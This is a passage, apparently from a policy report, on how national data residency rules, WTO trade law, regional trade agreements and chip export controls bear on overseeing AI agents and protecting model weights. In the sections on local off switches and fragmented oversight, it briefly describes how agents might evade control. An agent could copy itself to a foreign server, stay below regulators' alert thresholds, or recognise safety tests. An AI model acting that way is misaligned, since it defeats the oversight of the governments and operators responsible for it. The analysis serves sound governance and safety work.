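| Ordinary information on at least 1 million people, or sensitive information on at least 10,000 | A government security assessment |
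| Any important data, or any personal information from a critical infrastructure operator | A government security assessment |

Emergencies, travel bookings and some staff records are exempt. Certification became available in January 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Data Privacy and Cybersecurity 2025 Year in Review* (2026). The same month, Shanghai's regulator publicised penalties in two cases of illegal data exports, one involving a hotel company (Conventus Law).

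An assessment is valid for three years, long enough for a developer to replace an agent several times. Companies have to treat data as important only if a regulator has said it is, so under these provisions a developer could export a model's weights unless a regulator had listed them as important.

### The United States

The American rule of 2025 depends more on who can access the data than on where it is stored. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Data Security* calls the restrictions "effectively export controls". They apply to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and to companies and people with specified ties to those countries. An American company may store its data in Ireland, but it can violate the rule even with data stored in Ohio if engineers in Shanghai have access to that data without the required safeguards.

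The rule bans selling covered data to these buyers and any deal that gives them bulk genetic data. "Bulk" can mean data on as few as 100 Americans. Contracts with suppliers, employees and investors are legal if the company follows federal security requirements, pays for an independent audit every year and keeps records for ten years. *Act before the notice arrives* (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026) reports that every part of the rule has been in effect since October 2025. Civil fines can reach $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, and a wilful violation can bring 20 years in prison.

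Private citizens cannot sue under the rule, so some are suing under a wiretapping law instead. That law normally allows a company to intercept a message if one party consents, but not if the purpose is to commit a crime or civil wrong. The plaintiffs argue that sending the data to a listed country is such a wrong, and in June 2026 a court allowed one of these cases to continue.

### When two states give opposite orders

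In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over and won on appeal. The government asked the Supreme Court whether an American provider must comply with such a warrant (U.S. Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). Meanwhile, Google spread its customers' emails over so many servers that it could not always tell which country held them.

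Congress settled the question with the CLOUD Act in 2018, before the court ruled. Title 18 of the U.S. Code now requires a provider to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored.

Suppose an American cloud company stores a Lyon hospital's records in Marseille, and an American court orders the company to produce them. The GDPR does not recognise a foreign court's order as a reason for the transfer unless the order is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. The company may therefore have to break either American or EU law. China goes further and forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval.

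The CLOUD Act lets a provider challenge some orders that would violate the law of a country that has a data-access agreement with the United States, such as Britain or Australia. If an order would violate any other country's law, the provider depends on the judge's discretion. In June 2025 an executive of Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French approval.

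A hospital can protect records stored with a cloud company by encrypting them and keeping the only key, so that the company has nothing readable to hand over. But an agent has to read the records to work with them, and the chips running it need its weights in usable form. Whoever controls the running machines can therefore get at more than someone who controls only the storage.

### A residency rule for agents

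The closest proposal to a residency rule for agents covers "sovereign cloud" services, which are meant to stay under a government's own laws. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed in June, would create four assurance levels for cloud services that public bodies buy. Three non-EU companies control more than 70% of the European cloud market.

The lowest level in the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act requires an EU provider that keeps customers' data in the EU (Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*). The third level requires European ownership and control, though the Commission could admit companies from approved countries that have no measures that could force a provider to disrupt its service. The highest level allows no foreign interference. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, indicated that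 the CLOUD Act makes the stricter levels "difficult to reach", according to Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026).

A full residency rule for agents would go further. For example, hospitals in Chile might want to use an American company's agent to manage their records and order medicines.

1. Chile licenses a data centre in Santiago. The developer sends it an encrypted copy of the weights, and a register records where every legal copy is.
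2. The hospitals' requests go to Santiago, and the agent runs there.
3. A separate system records each file the agent opens, each tool it uses and each outside address it contacts. The agent cannot alter this log, and the Chilean regulator gets a copy.
4. A Chilean operator, on call at all hours, can disconnect the agent and then stop its machines without the developer's permission.

Each step resembles something that a government, company or researcher has already tried or proposed, though mostly for other reasons.

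| Step | Closest existing rule or proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in licensed centres | Researchers at RAND, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that developers keep all copies on a few closely watched systems | The aim was to prevent theft, not to give each country a copy |
| Agents run locally | OpenAI and SAP announced a service in 2025 for German public bodies, to be hosted in Germany | A commercial offer, not a legal duty |
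| Logs at home | India has required organisations since 2022 to keep 180 days of computer logs under Indian jurisdiction | Covers security logs, not an agent's reasons or instructions |
| A local operator | The EU's AI Act requires foreign providers of high-risk AI to appoint a representative in the EU | The representative handles documents and has no switch |

In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, but did not tie them to a territory. Politicians and chip sellers use "sovereign AI" loosely for anything from a national data centre to a model trained in the local language, and a country can have both without being able to shut an agent down.

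### What location gives a government

When an agent runs inside a country, the government can take action against its operator. Unlike Hugging Face after the July intrusion, Chile would know which company ran the agent, and could search the building, question the staff or withdraw the licence.

A data residency rule also gives the government logs, though reading them would be difficult. An inspector who read one entry every ten seconds would get through 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so if the country's agents took 40 million actions a day, the regulator would need nearly 14,000 inspectors. In practice, it would use AI to read most of the entries and people to examine the suspicious ones.

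The switch is the most valuable of the three, because a local operator could use it in seconds, before any dispute over jurisdiction was settled. But it stops only the machines in Santiago, and the agent could already have rented a server in Frankfurt and started a second program there. Chile would also know little about how the agent would behave in new situations, because hosting a file of weights does not reveal what the developer trained the model to do.

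A government can also abuse its power over local operators. In 2021 Apple and Google removed a Russian opposition voting app from their stores after Russian authorities threatened to prosecute the companies' local staff. A regulator that can arrest an operator can make it stop a dangerous agent, but could also make it stop one that helps journalists. Agent logs could be a greater privacy risk than most data that residency rules now cover, since they would record what people asked their agents to do. Requiring a court order for access to individual users' logs would reduce this risk, at least in countries with independent courts.

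### An agent that acts from abroad

Suppose an agent runs legally in Canada for a Canadian company and damages a hospital's systems in Chile. It has no Chilean users, so a rule covering agents that serve Chilean users does not apply to it. Its logs and off switch are in Canada.

Chile could ask for the logs through a legal assistance treaty. A 2013 US presidential review found that such requests to the United States averaged about ten months. At the average pace of the July attack, agents would take about 1.2 million actions in that time.

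Chile could instead claim authority over acts abroad, as China has done. JunHe explains that China's revised cybersecurity law applies to any foreign activity that endangers the country's cybersecurity, and that regulators can freeze assets when the harm is serious. The threat of a freeze might worry a multinational company, but not a small one with no assets in China, and a freeze comes only after the damage has been done.

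A residency rule would help here only if countries combined it with the agent registry and cross-border shutdown requests described earlier. A court could decide afterwards whether a request was justified. Governments would need to penalize false requests, or companies might persuade them to disrupt competitors in other countries.

### Stolen weights

A licensed data centre can make it harder to steal a model by limiting how much data leaves the site, as Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed in 2024. At four bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can send in under seven minutes. A centre that sends a million text answers a day, at 3 kilobytes each, needs only 3 gigabytes a day. If the limit were 5 gigabytes a day, a thief could use the other 2 gigabytes and would need 250 days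 to copy the model. The limit would have to be looser for agents that send large files or images.

Once someone steals a copy of a model, its location on the register is useless. The thief will not apply for a licence or keep a log, and may run the model in a country with no data residency rule. The register is also useless for tracking copies of open-weight models, whose licensing is a matter for export law.

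Residency rules may even make theft more likely, because if every country insists on running the best agents at home, developers have to send the weights to many more places. If each copy has a 2% annual risk of theft, as assumed earlier, the chance of at least one theft a year rises from 17% with nine copies to 45% with 30. A treaty could limit full copies to a few very secure sites and let other countries run weaker models at home. This would be safer, but many governments would object because they adopted residency rules to stop depending on someone else's machines.

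### A state without a data centre

Researchers at Oxford University counted only 32 countries with specialised AI data centres in 2025. Any other country that adopted a strict residency rule would have to go without the best agents or pay for a data centre that might stand idle much of the time.

A small state could instead run its agents abroad under its own law, as Estonia does with some of its data. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of its most important government databases in Luxembourg, on servers with protections similar to those of an embassy. The host would still control the building and the electricity, so the state would have to trust the host's promise not to interfere. A site that the host may not enter would also be a good place to hide a forbidden model, so the agreement would need an exception for international inspections.

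Logs are much easier to keep at home. If each logged action took up one kilobyte, 40 million actions a day would produce about 15 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard drive. The small state could also have the right to order a shutdown, but somebody abroad would have to carry it out. Several small states could improve their position by sharing a data centre and a regulator, since a host or developer would be more reluctant to lose all of them as customers.

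### What localisation costs

Most estimates of the cost of residency rules concern ordinary data. In 2014 the European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank that favours free trade, used an economic model to estimate that rules then planned or in force would reduce the EU's economic output by 0.4%, and that strict localisation throughout the economy would reduce it by 1.1%. A 2015 price comparison by Leviathan Security Group, a consultancy, found that companies forced to use local cloud services in some countries would pay 30% to 60% more for computing. Both studies are old, and neither includes the value of avoiding a foreign shutdown or an escaped agent, so they can't show whether a residency rule is worthwhile.

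Agents would probably be more expensive to localise than stored data because they need scarce chips. Suppose three regions, eight hours apart, each need 9,000 chips during their eight busiest hours and 3,000 the rest of the time. They would need 27,000 chips in total if each region had to run its agents locally, but only 15,000 if they could share, because only one region is busy at a time. A residency rule would therefore raise the number of chips needed by 80% in this example. Real demand is less regular, and some work can wait until night, which would reduce the difference.

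Governments could keep the cost down by applying residency rules only to agents that control important systems, such as power grids and hospital records. Under the Commission's similar proposal, a public body whose work is relevant to public order would need a higher level of assurance, as Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* explains. Trade agreements may restrict localisation, especially when a government cannot show that it is necessary.

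### Oversight in separate pieces

The most serious objection to data residency rules is that each regulator sees only the agents in its own country. Suppose every regulator investigates when it sees 1,000 suspicious attempts to enter other computers in a day. If copies of an agent in 12 countries make 100 attempts per country that day, the total is 1,200, but no regulator investigates. A more capable agent might learn the thresholds and stay below them.

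Each government would also be checking agents that its own economy profits from. If it is lenient, other governments may find out only when something goes wrong. Laws like China's, which forbid companies to give data to foreign authorities without approval, would give governments a legal reason to refuse requests for the logs. The United States and China could each claim that its agents were under strict local control, and neither could check the other's claim.

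Keeping national shutdown switches separate has some advantages. If one international body could stop every agent, anyone who captured or deceived that body would control them all. Separate switches also let a cautious country act when others hesitate. Governments could each keep their own switch and still send one another alerts and samples of their logs.

For logs, the Indian rule on company accounts is a better model than the Australian ban on exporting health records. Each country would keep a copy that nobody abroad could withhold, and foreign inspectors could see the entries they needed, with patients' names and business secrets removed. Weights need a much stricter rule because one leaked copy is enough to cause harm. They should move only between licensed sites, and only after inspectors from outside the receiving country have checked the receiving site's security. Few governments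 would now accept foreign inspectors in their national data centres, but without them other countries would have little way to check that an agent was where the residency rule required it to be.

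## Trade agreements and the World Trade Organization

A government that makes foreign agents run on local machines, or keeps out those it considers unsafe, restricts trade. The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers the main treaties on when its 166 members may do so. It already has binding rules and a court-like procedure for disputes, which most proposed AI institutions would have to create.

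### The rules that matter

WTO law contains two duties of equal treatment. A member must treat imports from any other member as well as it treats those from its most favoured trading partner, and it must treat imports no worse than similar domestic products. The second duty, called national treatment, covers goods in general, but it covers services only in sectors that a member has listed in its schedule of commitments under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Listing a sector usually also brings a duty of market access, which forbids limits such as quotas on the number of suppliers. Of the 141 schedules, 84 include computer services and 53 cover the whole sector.

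The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) governs product requirements and tests for goods. These must not restrict trade more than necessary, and members must give notice of important ones while they are still drafts. Since 1995 members have notified about 56,000 measures, raised concerns about some 830 of them in the TBT Committee, and taken only 11 disputes as far as a ruling. The committee discussed the EU's AI Act from March 2022 to June 2023, including whether regulators could demand source code. *From transparency to standards* (Azevedo, 2025) calls the committee a unique forum for governments to review one another's AI rules in advance. This review works well because governments can still change a draft.

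When talks fail, a panel of usually three experts rules on the complaint. Either side may appeal to the Appellate Body, but all seven of its seats are empty because the United States blocks appointments. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026, 132 members asked for the 102nd time to start filling the seats, and the United States again refused. American officials say the body invented rights and obligations that members never agreed to.

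A government that loses a WTO case can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members, so the ruling never becomes binding. The United States did this in February 2026 after losing a case over clean energy subsidies, as Kanth (2026) reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*. Some WTO members, including the EU and China, have agreed to send appeals in their disputes with each other to arbitrators instead. Others are discussing whether to make panel reports final.

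### An agent sold over a network

The GATS distinguishes four ways of supplying a service. If a company runs an agent on its own servers in Canada and a customer in Norway uses it online, the company supplies a service across a border. If it opens a data centre in Norway to serve that customer, it supplies the service through a commercial presence, for which Norway may have made different commitments. A robot containing an agent is a good, so the TBT rules apply to it. It is unclear whether a downloaded model is a good or a service. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade* describes the choice between goods and services as unresolved, although it determines which obligations apply.

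Governments wrote most of their schedules in the 1990s, without AI in mind, but the schedules may still cover agents. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state with an online betting industry, challenged American laws against remote gambling. The United States argued that it had made no commitment on gambling. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body found one in the American schedule under recreational services, and held that a ban on remote supply was a forbidden limit on the number of suppliers because it amounted to a quota of zero. Matsushita and Iino note that few of the original negotiators could have imagined how important cross-border supply would become.

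By the same reasoning, a country's old promise to open its market for computer services could cover AI agents. When the United States moved to bar downloads of the Chinese-owned apps TikTok and WeChat in 2020, China claimed that American commitments on advertising, computer services and several other sectors protected them, according to *Data-Driven Platform as Service*. Agents are also hard to classify because they can do many jobs. A government might treat an agent that keeps a company's accounts as an accountant, and its trade commitments might admit foreign software but not foreign accountants.

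### A safety test for foreign agents

Suppose a state has fully opened its market for computer services. It then bars foreign AI agents until they pass a test for unauthorised hacking and self-copying. Foreign agents must be tested at one of two laboratories, both inside the country, while domestic developers can test their own agents and send in the results. A foreign developer complains, and its government brings a case.

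The clearest breach is of national treatment, because foreign developers must wait for an outside test and their domestic competitors do not. Before finding a breach, the panel would need to decide that the foreign and domestic agents are similar enough to compare. It would be harder to decide whether a foreign agent that gives legal advice is similar to a domestic lawyer, who takes an exam but not a hacking test.

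The market access claim is weaker. The gambling laws shut out every remote supplier, whereas here any number of agents may enter if they pass the test. The state would argue that the test is a quality requirement, not a quota. But if the laboratories can test only five agents a year and 50 are waiting, the test looks more like a quota of five. The state would also breach its most-favoured-nation duty if it accepted results from an ally's laboratories but refused to consider equally good results from other countries' laboratories.

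The state could defend itself under the GATS general exceptions, which allow measures necessary to protect public morals, public order, or human life and health. The public order exception requires a serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. The state would probably rely on it for attacks on power grids and banks, and on the health exception for attacks on hospitals. The panel would then examine the defence in three steps.

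| What the panel asks | The state's answer | The complaining government's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the measure aim to protect public order or health? | The law says so, and agents broke into real companies in 2026 | Ministers promised voters that it would help local firms |
| Is it necessary? | No milder rule gives the same protection | The state could accept foreign laboratories' results |
| Does the state apply it fairly? | Foreign agents are harder to supervise | Domestic agents can be just as dangerous, and their developers test themselves |

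The United States recently lost a WTO dispute over its clean energy subsidies, which it had defended under the public morals exception for goods as a response to unfair Chinese practices. Zhou (2026) explains in *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk* that the panel gave members wide freedom to define their morals but found that these measures did not aim to protect them. Their text referred to economic and security concerns, and a bonus for using American steel expressed no moral disapproval of Chinese steel. The panel also pointed to American subsidies and market interventions that resembled the conduct the United States was condemning. A state that wants to defend an AI test should therefore state the danger in the law and should not fund untested agents of its own.

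To judge whether a measure is necessary, panels weigh the importance of its aim, how much it contributes to that aim and how much it restricts trade. They then compare it with any less restrictive alternatives that the complaining government proposes. Protecting hospitals is clearly important, but the test's contribution is harder to show. Capable agents may recognise when they are being tested, so the complaining government can argue that passing proves little. This argument gets stronger as agents become more capable, even though the danger also grows. The state requiring the test could reply that catching some dangerous agents is still worthwhile and that it has no better method.

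This state would probably lose on fairness. In the gambling case, the Appellate Body accepted that the American laws were necessary to protect public morals. But the defence failed because the United States had not shown that it applied its ban to domestic companies taking remote bets on horse races. Here, the state could largely fix the problem by sending all developers to the same laboratories and accepting any foreign laboratory that met published criteria.

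The clean energy case took 22 months from China's request for consultations to the panel's report. A ban normally stays in force during a case, and WTO remedies do not usually compensate companies for past losses, so a government that bans a dangerous agent can usually keep the ban in place until the case ends without owing compensation. If it loses, it can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case, unless both sides have accepted the arbitration arrangement. Even a final ruling can be hard to enforce. The United States did not comply with the ruling in the gambling case, and Antigua won only the right to suspend protection of American intellectual property worth up to $21 million a year.

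### The security exception

A state could also invoke national security. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty on goods, has a security exception that lets a member take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances. These include dealings in nuclear material, supplies for armed forces, and a time of war or "other emergency in international relations". The GATS has a similar clause.

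Governments had argued about the security exception for decades, but no panel had interpreted it until *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking its road and rail shipments to Central Asia. Russia replied that it alone could judge its security and that the panel had no power to review its claim. The panel disagreed in April 2019 (WTO 2019). It first established that it had jurisdiction, then decided for itself whether an emergency existed when Russia acted, and found that one had existed since 2014. It then left Russia to judge whether its measures were necessary, as long as they were plausibly linked to the emergency. The law firm Mayer Brown (2019) called this a relatively lax standard.

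Later panels used the same approach but did not always accept the defence. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency in its relations with Qatar. It let Saudi Arabia stop a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, but saw no plausible link between the emergency and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute people who pirated the broadcaster's programmes. In December 2022 panels ruled against US tariffs on steel and aluminium and a US rule requiring goods from Hong Kong to be labelled "China". They found no emergency serious enough to justify either measure.

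The United States rejected both rulings and appealed them to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members. It maintains that every state decides for itself what its security requires. According to Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, every panel to consider the question has rejected that view. In March 2026 the United States asked WTO members to adopt its reading as an official interpretation, under which a panel would only note that a government had invoked the exception. Its paper, quoted in IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), warns that "litigating matters of essential security is futile". An official interpretation needs the support of three-quarters of the members.

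The current exception is a poor fit for AI safety because it depends more on relations between governments than on how dangerous a product is. The United States and China could probably bar each other's agents by citing the high tension between them. Norway would find it much harder to bar an American agent, even one more likely to escape control, because an accident involving an ally's company hardly counts as an emergency in international relations.

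The clause also protects action that a member takes to fulfil its duties under the UN Charter for maintaining peace and security, and this protection may be more useful. If the Security Council adopted an AI resolution modelled on Resolution 1540, states could restrict trade to carry it out without having to prove an emergency of their own.

### Room for disguised protection

Members could amend the treaties to permit any measure that a state considers necessary to prevent a loss of control over AI. But if a government banned untested foreign agents, other members would struggle to tell whether it feared those agents or wanted to protect a local developer. Either kind of government would cite the Hugging Face intrusion, and either might sincerely believe its stated reason.

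A panel trying to avoid the worse mistake would have to be very lenient. Suppose that striking down a sincere safety ban does harm *H*, and upholding a protectionist ban costs *C* in lost trade. If the panel thinks a ban is sincere with probability *p*, it should uphold the ban when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*). If *H* is 20 times *C*, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. The panel would uphold nearly every ban, and protectionist governments would soon notice. Requiring proof of past harm would stop most of these governments, but nobody can supply that proof for a superintelligent agent that does not exist yet.

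The steel case shows that this worry is plausible. The United States said its tariffs protected national security, but two of the four countries that won rulings against them, Norway and Türkiye, are its NATO allies.

Applying the same test to domestic and foreign companies is the best available check on protectionism, since a bad rule then also hurts the country that wrote it. But this does little in a country with no developers of its own, and a government can still write a test that favors its national champion. Another option is compensation. In December 2024 the Biden administration proposed letting a country hurt by a security measure seek "rebalancing", such as lower tariffs on other goods, without a ruling on the measure itself. This would keep a genuine security ban in place and make a protectionist one more expensive, though a poor country might be unable to afford even the genuine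 one. IELP Blog asks whether the Trump administration still supports the idea.

### Source code and local computers

Some regional agreements limit AI oversight more directly than the WTO does. The CPTPP is a Pacific trade agreement whose members include Japan, Canada, Chile and Britain, and the USMCA covers the United States, Mexico and Canada. Their digital chapters contain these clauses:

| | CPTPP | USMCA |
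|---|---|---|
| Source code | No member may demand it as a condition for importing, selling or using software | The same, and extends to algorithms expressed in the code |
| Limits and exceptions | Covers only mass-market software and leaves out critical infrastructure; a state may require changes to make software lawful | A regulator or court may demand code for a specific investigation, inspection or case, if it keeps the code confidential |
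| Local computers | No member may require a company to use them as a condition of doing business, unless a legitimate public policy needs it | The same ban, without the public policy exception |

Both agreements also have general exceptions borrowed from the GATS and a security exception that does not require an emergency. Their digital chapters largely exclude government procurement, so a health ministry could still insist on seeing the code of an agent it buys for public hospitals.

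Neither source code clause mentions weights. Source code normally means instructions that people write in a programming language, and weights are not such instructions. The USMCA defines an algorithm as a sequence of steps, but it protects only algorithms expressed in source code, and nobody writes a model's weights in source code. A developer could argue that weights deserve the same protection because they determine what the software does. No panel has decided the point, but the ordinary meaning of "source code" favours the regulator. That reading has a strange result, because a government could demand the weights, which would be disastrous to lose, but not a training script that might reveal a hidden goal.

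The bans on requiring source code leave room for testing. Inspectors can give an agent tasks and watch what it does without seeing its code. The bans cover conditions for importing, selling or using software, so they would arguably not stop inspectors from examining code before a training run, which MIRI's draft treaty requires. It is less clear that they allow routine code checks before every sale. Under the USMCA, a regulator would have to present each check as a specific inspection.

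A residency rule would conflict with the CPTPP's clause on the location of computing facilities. If Chile required private hospitals to use agents hosted in Santiago, a Canadian developer could object under that clause. Chile would answer that its police need physical access to an off switch, and would have to explain why a remote switch or a copy of the logs was not enough. An American developer could not use the CPTPP, because the United States is not a member.

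### The e-commerce talks of 2026

WTO members have spent years negotiating common rules for digital trade, including rules on source code, data flows and localisation. The United States withdrew its support for strong clauses on these subjects in 2023, and the group that finished an E-Commerce Agreement in July 2024 left them out. Digital Watch's *E-commerce agreement expected to move forward on an interim basis* describes what the agreement still covers, including electronic signatures, paperless trade, data protection and a promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The omissions help AI safety because participating governments remain free to inspect code.

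The E-Commerce Agreement cannot formally become part of the WTO's rules without the consent of every member. On 28 March 2026, at a ministerial conference in Cameroon, 66 members with about 70% of world trade decided to start applying it among themselves, according to eTrade for all's *Members adopt a pathway to bring E‑Commerce Agreement into force* (2026). China took part, but Third World Network reports that the United States did not. In July, the United States and Brazil joined India and Pakistan in questioning the agreement's status at the WTO, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). The group now has 67 members, including Switzerland, which is still consulting the public and will finish in January 2027 (Ziegler, *WTO*, 2026).

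The same conference failed to renew a promise by all WTO members, in place since 1998, not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The promise expired on 30 March (World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé*, 2026), and a later meeting of the WTO's General Council also ended without a decision on it (Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*). Countries outside the new agreement may now try to charge duties on imported software, which could raise revenue but would not make AI agents safer. Members that could not agree on customs duties are unlikely to agree soon on rules for superintelligence.

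Smaller groups of countries have moved faster. By 2024 four "digital economy agreements" were in force, all involving Singapore. They encourage cooperation on AI but require little. New Zealand, which belongs to one of them, now leaves source code clauses out of its agreements. In 2021 a tribunal there found that the CPTPP's clause breached the country's founding treaty with the Māori, after experts warned that biased algorithms could escape scrutiny.

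### Shared standards and shared tests

Trade law can also make safety rules easier to adopt. Under the TBT Agreement, a technical regulation is presumed not to obstruct trade unnecessarily if it follows a relevant international standard and serves a legitimate aim such as safety. If an international standard for testing agents existed, a state that based its rules for robots on it would start any dispute over those rules with an advantage. The GATS offers much weaker support for rules that follow international standards, so a state would gain less by applying the standard to agents sold online.

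A relevant standard must also measure the right thing. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers how a company organises its work. A company could follow it faithfully and still release an agent that breaks into hospitals. (The part on the new bodies of 2026 discusses who is writing evaluation standards.)

Mutual recognition agreements would let countries share the work of testing. A Japanese laboratory could test an agent against Britain's requirements, and Britain would accept the certificate. Suppose a developer sells in 20 countries, updates its agent every month, and pays $500,000 for each test. It would pay $120 million a year for 240 separate national tests, but only $6 million for 12 tests if every country accepted the same results. Estimates suggest that recognition agreements for ordinary products raise the value of exports by 15–40%.

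The savings come with a serious danger, because a developer could try one laboratory after another until its agent passed. If each of the 20 countries had a laboratory with an independent 5% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous agent, a developer that tried them all would have a 64% chance of getting at least one certificate. Countries would therefore need a shared record of failed tests and a rule that one failure blocks the agent everywhere until the developer fixes it. They would also have to agree on how large an update requires a new test. The GATS allows a few countries to recognize each other's tests, but they must give other countries a fair chance to show that their own tests are as good.

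### Trade only with participants

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best precedent for using trade to bring countries into a safety agreement. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its members banned imports of these chemicals from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. They later stopped importing listed products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, from non-members. By 2009 every UN member state had joined.

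A simple model shows how the trade measures helped. Suppose a country would save 3 by staying out but lose 5 if it could not trade these goods with anyone. If members account for a share *s* of the world market, staying out costs the country 5*s* in lost trade, so it joins once *s* exceeds 60%. No other country has enough reason to join when members hold half the market, but every country does when they hold two-thirds. The Protocol's negotiators required members to account for at least two-thirds of world consumption before it could enter into force, which is above the threshold in this example.

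Trade pressure was only part of the reason for the Protocol's success. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and they could profit from selling substitutes. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and a fund to help pay for the change. The Protocol also let members trade with a non-member that could show it was obeying the limits. This exception made the trade ban easier to defend under WTO law, because the ban depended on what a country did and not only on whether it had signed. No government ever challenged the ban at the WTO.

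An AI agreement could copy much of this. Its members could open their markets only to agents from countries that accepted the same tests and inspections, whether or not those countries had joined, and could help poorer members pay for safe systems. They could also use export controls to stop chip sales to countries that refused. These measures might well persuade a country to comply if its developers mainly want foreign customers.

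Trade penalties are much less likely to persuade a country that wants superintelligence for power. If it expects to gain more from staying out than it can lose in trade, it will stay out even when every other country has joined. No company has a substitute that offers the same advantage without the danger. The United States and China also have very large domestic markets, so losing foreign customers would hurt them less than it would hurt a smaller country.

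Model weights and AI agents are harder for customs officers to check than a cylinder of gas because they cross borders through networks. Products that a forbidden agent helped to design are even harder to identify. In 1993, the members of the Montreal Protocol decided that it was impractical to ban goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any, such as electronics cleaned with them. A drug or computer chip designed by a forbidden AI would pose the same problem.

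The ozone agreement could also tolerate some cheating. Smugglers sold large amounts of CFCs in the 1990s, but damage to the ozone layer depends on total emissions, so the layer could still recover as long as most countries complied. An agreement on superintelligence, however, could fail because of a single project. Trade restrictions would therefore be most useful for ordinary commercial agents, where keeping most unsafe products out of most markets would prevent a lot of harm.

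## Export controls on chips and models

An export control is a national rule that requires a licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. Customs officers may never find a forbidden agent at the border, but a government can use export controls to try to stop the chips or weights the agent needs from leaving the country that makes them. Governments usually defend such rules under the WTO's security exception. The United States has controlled AI chips this way since 2022, and in June 2026 it used the same law to cut off access to two AI models for users around the world.

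### Lists, licences and foreign goods

An American exporter first looks up its product on the Commerce Control List, which gives each item a code. The code and the destination largely determine whether the exporter needs a licence. The exporter must also check who will use the product and for what, because even ordinary items need a licence if they are going to certain companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, handles applications, and the State, Defense and Energy departments review them.

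Under US law, an export can occur without anything crossing a border. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to China, unless the colleague is a permanent US resident.

American export controls also apply to many goods made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan can need an American licence if the factory used American technology or equipment. In 2020 the United States extended this rule against the Chinese company Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei.

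The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose a licence requirement on a company immediately, without public consultation, by sending it a private "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China, often before publishing broader restrictions.

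### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls through CoCom, a committee that began work in 1950 and eventually had 17 members. They kept common lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc, and any member could veto another's request for an exception. Each government still enforced the controls itself. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine misdescribed its machine tools to Japanese officials and sold them to a Soviet shipyard, which could use them to make quieter submarine propellers.

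CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded it two years later. Its 42 members include Russia but not China or Taiwan. They set control lists by consensus, but each member writes the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions, which other members cannot veto.

The Wassenaar lists change slowly. In 2013 the members agreed to control tools for operating software that breaks into computers, which is probably the closest item on the lists to a hacking agent. Security researchers protested that the wording would stop them from sharing warnings, and the United States put its version into force only in 2022. Consensus became harder after Russia invaded Ukraine that year. In 2024 the United States and several allies each introduced similar controls on chipmaking equipment and quantum computers without waiting for Wassenaar to agree.

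CoCom's members could agree on a veto because they had a common adversary. An AI regime would need to include adversaries as members, as Wassenaar includes Russia, and would probably have to accept slower or fewer decisions.

### Where the leverage comes from

Nvidia designs most of the advanced AI chips in California, using software from a handful of mostly American companies. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and buys many of its chemicals from Japanese companies. The ASML machines that print the chips depend on German mirrors and American light sources. Of the three makers of high-speed memory, two are South Korean and one is American. A government that controls any of these steps can slow production everywhere.

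The United States has the most leverage because its technology is used in nearly every step of chipmaking, but it needs help from other countries. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China, and both the Netherlands and Japan tightened their controls in 2023 after American pressure.

China has its own leverage because it refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). In October 2025, China announced a rule covering foreign goods that contain small amounts of Chinese rare earths, then suspended it weeks later as part of a truce with Washington.

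### American chip policy since 2022

American policy towards China has tightened and loosened several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | China needs a licence for the most powerful AI chips |
| October 2023 | Limits tighten after Nvidia designs chips just below the old ones |
| January 2025 | The AI diffusion rule extends licensing to most of the world |
| April 2025 | Washington halts sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for China |
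| May 2025 | Commerce announces that it will rescind the diffusion rule |
| July 2025 | Washington allows H20 sales again |
| January 2026 | BIS starts reviewing applications for the much stronger H200 case by case |
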